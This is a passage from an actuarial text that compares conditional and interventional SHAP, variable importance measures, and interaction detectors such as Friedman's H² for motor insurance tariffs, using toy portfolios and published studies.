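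Both groups of researchers found in experiments that their own method was more accurate, but each measured errors against its own definition of the correct value, so the results cannot settle the dispute. Aas and colleagues simulated ten skewed, dependent factors, fitted XGBoost and measured errors against the conditional values. The mean absolute error was 1.182 for KernelSHAP, 1.181 for the usual TreeSHAP and 0.199 for their best method. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured errors against the interventional value, which is each coefficient times the factor's distance from its mean.

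The conditional rule is also much harder to apply, because the distribution of the unknown factors has to be estimated and differs for every coalition. Aas and colleagues tried a normal distribution, a Gaussian copula (which combines each factor's own distribution with the normal distribution's pattern of dependence) and a weighted average over the most similar training cases. The weighted average worked best with up to about three known factors, and the normal distribution worked best with more, so they recommend combining the two.

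Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* why the simpler method of averaging only over exact matches fails. If each of a case's values is unique in the data, matching on any factor leaves only the case itself. Whichever factor is added first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every factor the same Shapley value. In a tariff, population density comes close to this situation because it takes so many values.

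### Causes, information and the question asked

Rozenfeld objects that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation. With two factors, its values are the average of two causal accounts. If age determines the bonus-malus level, youth gets the whole change from 0.173 to 0.555, or 0.381, and the level gets the remaining 0.139. If the level determines age, youth gets zero and the level gets 0.520. The averages are the conditional SHAP values, 0.191 for youth and 0.329 for the level. But the second account can't be right, because a claims record doesn't affect a driver's age.

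This objection is a good reason not to read conditional values as causes, but a less convincing reason to abandon them, because someone who uses age to guess an unknown bonus-malus level is not claiming that one causes the other.

An actuary who accepts that age affects the level could use the first account alone, which gives factors of 1.46 for youth and 1.15 for the level. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss a proposal of this kind by Frye and others, which counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. They consider the results' high sensitivity to the analyst's causal assumptions a serious limitation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes the value function so that the known factors are set by intervention and can affect the other factors.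 A factor then gets zero only if it has neither a direct nor an indirect effect.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on the question. They first considered loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs of a logistic regression by SHAP value and set them to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is expected, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change from setting an input to its average, but it is also the change an applicant cares about. Likewise, in the B-only tariff, a young driver who grew older but stayed at the same bonus-malus level would pay the same premium.

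In their second example, Chen and colleagues simulated a search for the genes behind a drug response, which depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 because it also credited the dropped genes.

A pricing team that wants to know which factors carry information about risk is in a similar position, but it has a faster option. Chen and colleagues found that interventional SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads coefficients over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

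### One network for every conditional expectation

Richman and Wüthrich made the conditional calculation practical for a French motor tariff by training one surrogate network that predicts the original network's rate when some factors are hidden. Using a separate model for each set of known factors would have meant fitting 512 of them.

Each policy appears three times in the training data:

1. With all factors visible, and the original network's prediction as the target.
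2. With all factors hidden, and the portfolio average as the target.
3. With each factor hidden at random with probability one half, and the original prediction as the target.

The third version trains the network to predict the conditional expectations. Suppose the only input is that a driver in the toy portfolio is young. Of the 25 matching policies, 20 have a target of 16 claims per 100 years and five have a target of 8. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the 25 targets, 14.4. Hiding factors at random makes every coalition equally likely, so the network learns the conditional expectations for all coalitions together.

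When a numeric factor is hidden, the network still needs a number as input. Richman and Wüthrich took these numbers from a real policy whose predicted rate is within 0.1% of the portfolio average, so the network can give the same answer whether the inputs represent "everything hidden" or that policy. For brands and regions, they added an extra level that means "hidden".

The surrogate predicted test claims as well as the original network, with a Poisson deviance of 23.847 against 23.849 (in hundredths). With all factors hidden, it matched the constant prediction almost exactly. With only driver age or only the bonus-malus level visible, its curve stayed close to the original network's average predictions. The large majority of coalitions contain several factors, and these are harder to check.

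For the 83-year-old discussed earlier and a 20-year-old, the explanations in claims per 100 years were:

| Policyholder | Factor | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 83, level 62 | Driver age | +3.1 | +3.9 |
| | Bonus-malus level | +5.4 | +4.7 |
| Aged 20, level 100 | Driver age | +5.5 | −0.9 |
| | Bonus-malus level | +5.1 | +10.8 |

Conditional and interventional SHAP nearly agree for the 83-year-old. For the 20-year-old, conditional SHAP splits the increase about equally between age and bonus-malus level, while interventional SHAP attributes all of it to bonus-malus level and gives a small discount for age. Part of the difference comes from the surrogate, which predicts 13.8 claims for this driver, while the original model predicts 14.5.

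Richman and Wüthrich prefer the conditional explanation for the young driver. Their data contain essentially no 20-year-olds with a level below 90, so the interventional values depend on predictions that no claims data could correct. They also object that causal arguments for the interventional rule rest on strong assumptions, such as no unmeasured confounders. That objection does not apply to Janzing and colleagues, whose argument is only about a program's inputs and output. The lack of data is the more serious problem, because the rate the program returns for a 20-year-old at level 50 is arbitrary.

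Even so, the table doesn't prove that extrapolation distorted the interventional explanation. The B-only tariff's formula is correct everywhere, yet it produces the same pattern, in which the interventional rule attributes everything to the level and the conditional rule splits the credit. The French network may simply set young drivers' premiums through their bonus-malus level.

The sum for the two factors is much more stable, at 8.5 or 8.6 for the older driver and 10.6 or 9.9 for the younger one. Aas and colleagues recommend presenting correlated factors as a group for this sort of reason. If the log rate is a sum of group effects and the groups are independent, both rules give exactly the same group totals.

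Grouping does not always remove the disagreement. Aas and colleagues sorted 28 bank-account variables into 12 groups to explain predictions of mortgage default. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

### Problems that neither rule solves

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Shapley's uniqueness theorem does much less to single out one method when there are so many ways to define the game. They prefer Baseline Shapley, which compares a case with a single reference case, and they prove a uniqueness result for it about the model itself. If the reference is an older driver with a low bonus-malus level, Baseline Shapley gives the B-only tariff factors of 1 for youth and 2 for the bonus-malus level, as in the formula. But the insurer then has to justify its choice of reference driver.

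Kumar and colleagues find neither rule satisfactory. The interventional rule depends on predictions for unrealistic cases, and the conditional rule requires a second model of how the factors are related. The conditional values also change when the analyst adds a redundant factor. Suppose factor C always equals B, much as area code nearly duplicates population density. Including C lowers the young driver's loading for age from 21% to 14%, although the tariff, the portfolio and the premium stay the same.

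They also criticise how SHAP handles multiplicative models. If a prediction is the product of independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share, however large or small its value. For tariffs, working on the log scale avoids this particular problem.

A SHAP value also does not show how the prediction would change if a feature changed, as with the new French car earlier. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the SHAP value is +2, but raising x would lower the prediction, which is already at its maximum.

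*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader result. It covers every method whose values add up to the prediction and are linear in the model, including SHAP. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, these methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, for instance near a given case, though the theorem does not show that they always fail. A GLM is simple enough to avoid the problem, because dividing an interventional SHAP value by the factor's distance from its mean gives the coefficient. For flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly, which can work better than an attribution.

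The computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have constructed examples in which irrelevant factors get large SHAP values. They call a factor relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of factors whose values are enough to fix the prediction. The same problem occurs in a variant of the toy tariff. Suppose the model predicts 16 claims per 100 years for everyone with a high bonus-malus level, and at a low level 12 for young drivers and 8 for older ones. For a young driver with a high level, the level alone fixes the prediction, so age is irrelevant. Interventional SHAP still gives youth a multiplier of 1.15. If the model predicted 32 instead of 12 for the five young drivers with a low level, youth would get a multiplier of 1.62 and the bonus-malus level 0.97.

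The SHAP value for youth can fairly be defended as the answer to a different question. It comes entirely from a comparison among drivers whose level is unknown, where being young does raise the expected price. But a policyholder who sees a factor of 1.62 for age will probably think that an older driver with the same record would pay less.

### Newer methods and a reporting rule

Recent work has mostly made conditional SHAP easier to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on many tables, which can predict on a new dataset without further training. It treats the conditional version as standard and leaves the interventional version aside. *InstaSHAP* (2025), which links SHAP to additive models, also uses the conditional version, on the grounds that the alternatives give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little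 to the data's structure. This argument is weak for a tariff, because the model's algebra determines the price.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but fills in unknown factors only with realistic combinations. It also says that anyone who publishes Shapley values should name the rule used to calculate them. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) had already argued that the right rule depends on the purpose. An insurer should at least name its rule, since the 20-year-old's age adds 5.5 claims under one rule and subtracts 0.9 under the other.

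An actuary can also reduce the conflict before fitting the model by making the rating factors less correlated, because the choice of rule matters less when the factors are closer to independent. *Responsible Machine Learning with Insurance Applications* suggests replacing the number of years a driver has held a licence with the age at which the driver got it, which is often less correlated with the driver's current age. An actuary could similarly replace the bonus-malus level with its difference from the best level a driver of that age can have.

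### Factors that stand in for a protected characteristic

The choice of rule matters legally and ethically when a rating factor correlates with a characteristic that an insurer is not allowed to use. For the same 100 policies as before, let A = 1 now mark members of a protected group and B = 1 mark residents of certain districts. The tariff uses only the district.

Interventional SHAP gives the protected characteristic zero, which correctly shows that the tariff does not use it directly. Conditional SHAP gives group members a factor of 1.21, because membership carries information about the district and hence the price. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to find hidden dependence on a sensitive factor. In their health data, body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not include it. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find such dependence.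 Both methods require the insurer to know who belongs to the group. Kumar and colleagues note that the usual TreeSHAP cannot detect this dependence, because the trees contain no information about factors left out of the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi warn of the opposite error, where an auditor who sees a nonzero conditional SHAP value may conclude that the tariff uses the characteristic when it doesn't. The audit's result can also depend on which redundant factors the auditor includes.

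Nor does conditional SHAP show whether the district is a legitimate rating factor. Consider two cases:

| | Claims depend only on district | Claims depend only on group |
|---|---|---|
| True rates per 100 years | 16 and 8 by district | 16 and 8 by group |
| District-only tariff | 16 and 8 | 14.4 and 8.5 |
| Interventional factor for group members | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conditional factor for group members in those districts | 1.21 | 1.15 |
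| Share of the log difference credited to the group | 37% | 37% |

In the right-hand column, the district has no effect on claims and is only a proxy. Conditional SHAP still assigns the group the same share in both columns, because that share depends only on the correlation.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two rules on four prediction tasks from US census data by trying to predict the protected characteristic from the SHAP values. In the toy portfolio, the district's SHAP value ranks a random group member above a random non-member 87% of the time in both columns, counting ties as half. If the auditor also includes the group's own conditional SHAP value, the figure is 100% for any nonzero correlation.

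To tell the two cases apart, the insurer needs a claims model that includes the protected characteristic. Richman and Wüthrich mention discrimination-free insurance pricing, which starts from such a model and averages over the characteristic using its distribution in the whole portfolio. This applies the interventional rule to the price. In the left-hand column, it leaves the rates at 16 and 8. In the right-hand column, everyone pays for 10 claims per 100 years, and the surcharge for the district disappears. Leaving the characteristic out of the model amounts to the conditional rule and produces the rates of 14.4 and 8.5.

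Interventional SHAP can also be manipulated. Slack and others, cited by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations look fair. An auditor who suspects this can compare the tariff's prices for real policies that differ in the protected characteristic but are similar in the other factors.

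## Ranking rating factors by importance

SHAP values for one policy rank the factors for that policy only. A pricing team deciding where to spend its time needs a ranking for the whole portfolio, and most modelling software prints one, called "variable importance". Lorentzen and Mayer point out in their lecture notes that this term has no mathematical definition. Two programs can therefore rank the same model's factors differently without either being wrong.

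### Four quantities with one name

Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy when one factor's values no longer belong to the right policies. The actuary shuffles the column of factor j, leaves the other columns and the claims as they are, and computes

$$\text{PI}_j=\bar S\big(f,D^{(j)}\big)-\bar S(f,D)$$

where D is the dataset, D^(j) is the shuffled copy and S̄ is the exposure-weighted average deviance. Nobody refits the model. Ranking p factors on n policies takes n(p + 1) predictions, or 6.8 million for all of freMTPL2.

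Split gain exists only for trees. Every split in a tree lowers the loss on the training data by some amount ΔL, and the split gain of a factor adds up the reductions from the splits that use it:

$$G_j=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{s\in h_m,\;v(s)=j}\Delta L_s$$

Here M is the number of trees h, and v(s) is the factor used at split s. Actuaries often rescale the gains to add up to 100%.

Mean absolute SHAP is the average size of a factor's SHAP values over n policies, whatever their sign:

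$$I_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|$$

Finally, the spread of a PD or ALE curve g is its standard deviation over the portfolio:

$$V_j=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\left[g_j(x_{i,j})-\bar g_j\right]^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

Permutation importance and split gain measure how much a factor contributes to the model's accuracy, so computing them requires claims data. Mean absolute SHAP values and the spread of the ALE curve measure how much a factor changes the price, so an actuary can compute them for a portfolio without claims data.

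The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a tariff depends on three independent factors, and the true rate for a private diesel car is 8 claims per 100 years. Commercial use triples the rate but applies to only 3% of policies. Half the cars run on petrol, which raises the rate by 20%. Colour has no effect on claims, but the model charges 25% more for dark cars, also half the portfolio, because of a chance pattern in a small training set.

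| Factor | Model's relativity | True relativity | Permutation importance on new data (thousandths of deviance) | Mean absolute SHAP | Spread of the PD curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | 3 | 3 | 11.3 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Petrol | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Dark paint | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Permutation importance ranks commercial use first and paint last, and mean absolute SHAP reverses the order. Paint comes first under SHAP because it changes everyone's price, and SHAP values don't measure whether the change is justified. Commercial use comes last because its effect is large on a few policies but small on average. Permutation importance gives those few policies much more weight because the deviance grows roughly with the square of an error. The curve's standard deviation also squares differences, so commercial use leads that column as well.

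Permutation importance reveals that paint colour has no predictive value only if it is calculated on data held back from training. Dark cars did have more claims in the training data, so colour would look useful there. Split gain always has this weakness because it is calculated on the training data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) also mention that split gain can favour factors with many possible split points. For example, a tree can split population density at thousands of points but fuel at only one.

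Curve spread can also miss an important factor. In the earlier example f = x₁x₂ with independent inputs, the PD curves have zero spread, although each input has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.32. When the inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the ALE curve has a spread of 0.57, but the PD curve still has zero spread.

### Permuting correlated factors

Shuffling one column creates the same impossible policies as a PD plot, and the model's errors on them count towards the factor's importance.

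In the toy portfolio of 100 policies, where claims depend only on the bonus-malus level, several calculations give different importance values for the same factor. The table again uses thousandths of deviance per policy-year.

| Calculation | Bonus-malus level | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, B-only tariff | 20.8 | 0 |
| Permutation, rate of 32 in the sparse cell | 53.7 | 13.5 |
| Permutation of the level within age groups, or of age within levels, B-only tariff | 9.6 | 0 |
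| Dropping the factor and refitting | 4.9 | 0 |

The second row shows how extrapolation distorts the importances. The model is wrong for five policies in 100, yet the importance of the level more than doubles and age appears to matter. On average, shuffling age gives 15 of the 20 young drivers with a high level an older driver's age, which moves them into the cell with the wrong rate.

The last two rows, by contrast, are lower because age partly predicts the bonus-malus level, so the level adds less than its full effect. If the insurer drops the level and refits the model, age captures some of the level's effect. Dropping both factors together gives an importance of 10.8, but dropping them one at a time gives 4.9 and 0, so a list of single-factor importances does not show the joint figure.

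Correlated factors can also make each other look less important. Suppose we add a factor C that always equals the level, and the model gives each of them half the effect on the log scale. Shuffling either one then raises the model's error by 5.3 instead of 20.8, and dropping either one doesn't raise it at all because the other replaces it. The interventional SHAP importance of the level falls from 0.26 to 0.13, with the rest going to C. In a tree, the split gain goes to whichever copy the algorithm chooses at each split.

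SHAP rankings also depend on the value function. For the B-only tariff without C, age has a mean absolute SHAP value of zero under the interventional value function and 0.10 under the conditional one.

Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance in a simulation where they knew the correct ranking. They generated 2,000 observations of a linear function of ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and repeated this 50 times. The inputs x₁ to x₅ all had a coefficient of 1, and x₉ had a coefficient of 1.2. When all inputs were independent, permutation ranked them correctly for a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression. With a correlation parameter of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, permutation ranked these two above x₃, x₄ and x₅ for the forest and the network, and frequently above x₉. The ranking for the linear regression did not change.

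To find the cause, they fitted random forests to data in which only x₁ affected the outcome and x₂ was correlated with x₁. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended on x₁. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, a tree has to base its prediction on observations from one end of the data or the other. Changing x₂ alone therefore changed the prediction, and permutation assigned importance to x₂ even though it had no effect on the outcome. Neural networks' predictions in the same corners varied greatly from one fit to the next.

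Permutation can still be useful in some cases. A linear model extrapolates correctly if the true relationship is linear, and in the toy portfolio permutation gives a sensible figure for the B-only tariff. Problems arise when a flexible model is fitted to dependent factors, which is the usual situation in pricing.

### Alternatives to plain permutation

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing a factor and refitting, shuffling it and refitting, or replacing its values with draws that fit the policy's other factors. They prove that for a linear model these methods agree apart from a factor of two and small estimation errors. The last two rows of the toy table, 9.6 and 4.9, also have a ratio of about two to one. The title of the 2021 version, written with Zhou, states the drawback of these methods: variable importance "requires at least one more model".

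In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under the random forest's usual permutation measure but low when Hooker and Mentch shuffled each input and refitted the model. They warn that a team using the usual measure to select inputs might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, avoid refitting the main model. They convert each factor to a normal scale, predict it from the other factors, shuffle only the part the prediction leaves unexplained, and convert back. The new values have the right joint distribution if the dependence between the factors follows a Gaussian copula. The method suits ages and densities better than brands and regions, because the conversion relies on a natural order that brands and regions lack.

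One test used a linear regression with pairwise interactions, fitted to the values of 506 houses in the Boston area, in thousands of dollars. Plain permutation gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the house values, while the restricted version gave 0.72. SHAP also failed, giving the property tax rate a value of 448 for a house with a predicted value of 6, because the calculation used predictions as low as −1,000. A random forest on the same data was affected much less, which makes sense because it averages observed values and cannot predict a negative price.

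Borgonovo and colleagues also reused the ten-input simulation, but they judged the results by a different standard, which counts only what an input adds to the others. Under this standard, the correct importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x₂ rises to 0.9. This puts x₁ below x₇, whose coefficient is only half as large, whereas ranking by coefficient would tie x₁ with x₃. Both standards are defensible. An actuary needs the coefficient to know how strongly the tariff responds to a factor, and the unique contribution to know whether the insurer can stop collecting it.

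Their two importance indices based on ALE did worse. One averages the squared changes across the bins, so its value depends on the grid. For a straight-line effect, using ten times as many equal-width bins makes the index a hundred times smaller. Its ranking in the simulation was far from correct. The other index divides each change by the width of its bin, and it gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance they would have had if they were independent. The standard deviation of the ALE curve does not shrink like this as bins are added, but it does not capture any effect that averages out.

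### Recoding before modelling

Lorentzen and Mayer suggest replacing licence age (the years since the driver passed the test) with the number of years the driver lived without a licence. This recoding also reduces the problem for importance rankings.

Suppose driver age has a standard deviation of 14 years, and the age at which people get their licence has a standard deviation of 4 years and is unrelated to their current age. Driver age and licence age (the number of years since getting the licence) then have a correlation of 0.96. Recoding licence age as the age at which the driver got the licence reduces the correlation to zero. Shuffling the recoded variable still produces a few impossible drivers, such as a 20-year-old who passed the test at 35, but far fewer than shuffling licence age.

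Recoding also changes what the ranking means. If the log rate falls by 0.02 for each year of holding a licence, the original coding gives licence age a curve spread of 0.29 and driver age a spread of zero. The new coding gives driver age a spread of 0.28 and years without a licence a spread of 0.08, so driver age moves from last place to first although no price has changed. The driver age effect now compares people who got their licence at the same age, so it reflects experience. A team that compares rankings from two years should therefore check that the factors had the same definitions.

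### Rankings from motor tariffs

Lorentzen and Mayer ranked the seven factors of their French motor models by permutation, using the exposure-weighted Poisson deviance on held-out policies. Vehicle age came first in the GLM, the generalized additive model and the boosted trees, but the order of the other factors differed considerably between models. For the boosted trees, split gain and mean absolute SHAP, the latter computed on 2,000 policies, also put vehicle age first but ordered the other factors differently. The SHAP values showed that vehicle age moved the log rate up or down by about 0.16 on average, or roughly 17%, and fuel moved it by 0.03.

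The first place in the ranking is therefore well supported for these models, but the fourth means little. Even the first place depends on which factors the modeller included, and these models omit the bonus-malus level.

The bonus-malus level ranks first among the rating factors in the Belgian data used in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues, 2019). The paper studies 163,212 motor liability policyholders of one insurer in 1997 and models claim frequency and severity separately with regression trees, random forests and boosted trees. It fits each model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and ranks the rating factors in each version by split gain.

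For claim frequency, all three methods rank the bonus-malus level and the policyholder's age highest, followed by factors such as the car's power and the place of residence. The benchmark GLM, built by a separate procedure, contained the seven highest-ranked factors and the type of coverage, which ranked ninth.

The severity rankings were very dissimilar. Four of the six regression trees split only once, on type of coverage, and the other two added one split on the car's age. The forests and boosted trees used more factors but ranked them in different orders. Severity models can be trained only on policies with claims, and claim sizes are hard to predict. No method was clearly best at predicting severity on held-back data, whereas boosted trees were consistently best for frequency. Importance scores based on split gain always add up to 100%, so a ranking looks just as reliable when the model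 has found almost no signal. Coverage, the policyholder's age and the car's age were still the main factors in both the boosted trees and the severity GLM.

In *Prize-Winning Paper Tackles Machine Learning Actuarial Models*, Henckaerts reports that his co-author Côté has seen many Canadian insurers prefer gradient boosting when they use machine learning to predict claims. Each model also gives these insurers a ranking of rating factors by split gain, with little extra computation.

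In *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, Kuo and Lupton (2020) propose that actuaries, regulators and representatives of the public agree on the questions an insurer must answer about a model and the criteria for an acceptable answer. To answer their sample questions, they use permutation importance to show which predictors matter most, PD plots to show how the predicted cost changes on average with an input, and a breakdown that adds one factor at a time to show how each characteristic contributes to one policyholder's prediction.

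As an example, Kuo and Lupton built a neural network to estimate the expected claims cost of Brazilian motor policies, using 1,707,651 records from the first half of 2012. Of its six inputs (age range, sex, vehicle category, make, vehicle age and region), make ranked as the most important and sex as the least. Kuo and Lupton measured the loss by mean squared error, which a few very large claims can dominate, and they did not follow standard practice for tuning and validation because they needed the model only as something to explain. The ranking therefore illustrates the method but is weak evidence about Brazilian drivers.

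Correlated factors can distort an importance ranking in two ways. Shuffling a factor creates unrealistic records, which can inflate its importance. Several related factors may also each look less important than one of them would alone. An actuary therefore cannot assume that correlated factors always rank too high. A factor that ranks low overall can still affect the prediction for an individual policyholder. In one example, being a man aged 18 to 25 raised a policyholder's predicted cost, although sex was the least important factor in the model as a whole.

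Recent work still uses SHAP for ranking. In *Beyond Generalized Linear Models*, Reil (2024) drew SHAP bar charts for a GLM, two boosted-tree models and a neural network on a Dutch insurer's claims, and recommended that machine learning complement the GLM. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) lists the ten largest SHAP contributions to an XGBoost flood insurance model's prediction for one policy. The list shows a problem that also affects rankings for a whole portfolio.

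The model stores each category as a separate yes-or-no column, so one rating factor can appear several times. The largest single contribution is −0.041, for one of the basement columns. Another basement column contributes +0.018, and two columns for the cause of damage contribute +0.023 and +0.017. Adding up the listed columns for each factor gives +0.040 for the cause of damage, +0.027 for the building's age and −0.022 for the basement, so the basement falls from first place to third. For a portfolio ranking, the actuary should add up a factor's columns for each policy before taking absolute values. Otherwise positive and negative contributions add up instead of cancelling, and a factor with many levels ranks too high.

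### What a pricing team can do with a ranking

Rankings are most dependable for catching mistakes. If a factor that should hardly matter ranks first, it may contain information from after the event. Lorentzen and Mayer give the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave, using an input for years stayed that is filled in only for those who left. The cause of damage in the flood model deserves the same check before anyone uses such a model for pricing, because an insurer normally learns the cause only after a claim. Such a leak is usually large enough for any of the four measures to reveal it. If a factor well known to be strong ranks last, there may be an error in the data preparation.

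A ranking can also help identify which factors in the GLM need work. Lorentzen and Mayer compare the order in the GLM with the order in the boosted trees, because a factor that ranks much higher in the trees may have the wrong shape in the GLM or lack an interaction. In their French example, they gave vehicle age and driver age flexible curves and added an interaction between vehicle age and brand. The share of deviance explained on held-back policies rose from 0.98% to 3.3%, compared with 5.0% for the boosted trees. This is good evidence that a black box can help improve a GLM, but weaker evidence that the ranking helps, because vehicle age already came first in the original GLM and effect plots were needed to show that a straight line was wrong.

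These rankings are not enough to decide which factors to drop. Two near-duplicate factors can both look weak even though the tariff needs one of them, and a factor with a small average effect can matter a great deal to 3% of customers. The direct test is to refit the model without the factor and compare the deviance on held-back policies, removing related factors both singly and together. This measures how much predictive accuracy the insurer would lose with the model it would use afterwards. Nine factors require nine refits plus a few for the groups, which is practical for boosted trees on a motor portfolio.

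## Finding and testing interactions for a tariff

Refitting a GLM without a factor shows what that factor contributes, but it cannot reveal an interaction that the GLM never included. Unless an actuary adds a term for the interaction between vehicle age and brand, new cars of every brand get the same age relativity, even if those of one brand have far more claims than the others.

The number of coefficients in an interaction term depends on the two factors. Two numeric factors need one coefficient, for the product of their values. A numeric factor and a factor with J levels need J − 1, and two factors with R and S levels need (R − 1)(S − 1). The 11 brands and 21 regions in one version of freMTPL2 would therefore need 200. There are also many pairs to consider, 36 for nine factors and 1,225 for 50.

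*Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (Havrylenko and Heger, 2022) describes the usual way of finding interactions as slow and largely visual. Actuaries narrow the list of candidate pairs by expert judgement, then plot average claims for each combination of values. Because boosted trees find interactions automatically, an actuary can instead search a fitted model for strongly interacting pairs and add only those to the GLM. The GLM remains the tariff, which suits insurers because they prefer to improve an existing tariff gradually (Havrylenko and Heger, 2022).

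### Friedman's H² and its unnormalised version

The most common detector is Friedman's H², which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008. It compares the joint PD surface of two factors with their separate PD curves, after centring all three so that they average zero over the portfolio. Let Fᵢ be the height of the surface at policy i's values of the two factors, and rᵢ what remains of that height after subtracting the two curves. Then

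$$H^2=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i^2}{\sum_i w_i\,F_i^2}$$

H² is the share of the variation in the joint effect that the two main effects don't explain. The unnormalised version, H̃, is found by dividing the numerator of H² by the total weight and taking the square root. It measures the typical size of the interaction in units of the log rate.

In the toy portfolio, one tariff doubles the rate for a high bonus-malus level and multiplies it by a further 1.5 if the driver is also young. For this tariff, H² is 0.041 and H̃ is 0.091. The interaction raises the price of 20 policies in 100 by half, but it makes up only 4% of the joint effect because the main effects are large.

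H² depends on the scale used to compute it. A tariff with relativities of 2 for a high level and 1.5 for youth has no interaction on the log scale, so H² is zero on that scale, but it is 0.020 on the scale of rates.

H² also has the same problem with thin data as the PD plot. In the earlier example of a B-only tariff whose model wrongly doubles the rate for the five older drivers with a high level, H² is 0.163 and H̃ is 0.156, both well above the values for the real surcharge. When both factors have two levels, H̃ depends only on how far the four log rates depart from additivity, here by log 2 instead of log 1.5. It doesn't depend on which cell caused the departure, so an error on five policies can score higher than a surcharge on 20.

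### Second-order ALE and SHAP interaction values

The second-order ALE effect described earlier measures an interaction by making small changes to actual policies. To find interactions, an actuary can calculate the standard deviation of the effect's surface over the portfolio for every pair of features and rank the pairs by it. Doing this for all 36 pairs on the full freMTPL2 dataset would take about 98 million predictions.

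ALE's advantage over H² is greatest for pairs such as driver age and bonus-malus level, where PD calculations extrapolate. For factors with two levels, ALE does no better than H̃, because its only cell spans the whole table. ALE also requires brands and regions to be put in order, which is awkward because the strongest interaction in the French data involves brand. None of the freMTPL2 searches described below uses ALE.

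SHAP interaction values divide a single prediction among main effects and pairs. For factors j and k, the pair's amount is

$$\Phi_{jk}=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{j,k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{(p-1)!}\left[v(S\cup\{j,k\})-v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S\cup\{k\})+v(S)\right]$$

The bracket is what the two factors jointly add beyond what each adds alone. Software usually lists half of Φ under each factor. A factor's main effect is its SHAP value minus the halves listed under it.

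For the young driver with a high bonus-malus level in the toy tariff, the four coalition values were 0.254, 0.275, 0.795 and 1.099. The interaction is 1.099 − 0.275 − 0.795 + 0.254 = 0.284, and the separate effects are 0.020 for youth and 0.540 for the bonus-malus level. As factors, these are 1.33, 1.02 and 1.72. Ordinary SHAP gave youth a factor of 1.18, nearly all of which came from the interaction.

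An actuary can rank pairs by their average absolute interaction value over many policies. The calculation takes about p times as long as ordinary SHAP, so people use it mainly with TreeSHAP. The interaction values also depend on the rule for absent factors. For the tariff that depends only on the bonus-malus level, interventional SHAP correctly gives the pair an interaction value of zero. Conditional SHAP gives −0.381 for the same driver, which looks like a 32% discount for a combination the tariff does not contain.

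### How H² can put a negligible pair first

H² is a share, so it can be large when there is almost nothing to share. Gao and Sun illustrate this with four independent inputs that each equal −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model

$$f=10x_1+x_1x_2+\varepsilon x_3x_4$$

where ε is a small fitting error that vanishes as the model improves.

| Pair | Joint surface | Variance from main effects | Variance from interaction | H² | H̃ |
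|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 10x₁ + x₁x₂ | 100 | 1 | 1/101 | 1 |
| x₃ and x₄ | εx₃x₄ | 0 | ε² | 1 | ε |

The true pair scores 1/101 because x₁ has a large main effect. The spurious pair scores 1, however small ε is, because its surface consists entirely of the interaction. H̃ ranks the two pairs correctly when ε is below 1.

Let M be the variance of a pair's surface that comes from main effects and Δ the variance from the interaction. On a grid with independent weights, H² = Δ/(M + Δ). If pair u has the stronger interaction, H² is still higher for pair v exactly when M/Δ is larger for u than for v. Motor tariffs are prone to this error because factors such as driver age and bonus-malus level have strong main effects.

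Gao and Sun compared interaction measures on 12 functions with known interactions. They fitted XGBoost, ranked pairs of inputs by each measure and calculated the share of true interactions among the top 15. The share was 0.88 for the unnormalised interaction, 0.87 for TreeSHAP interaction values and 0.48 for H². In the runs they examined more closely, 88% of the false pairs in H²'s top 15 joined two inputs that had no effect. A tariff with nine well-chosen factors has few such inputs, so this problem should be milder than in a model with dozens of candidate variables.

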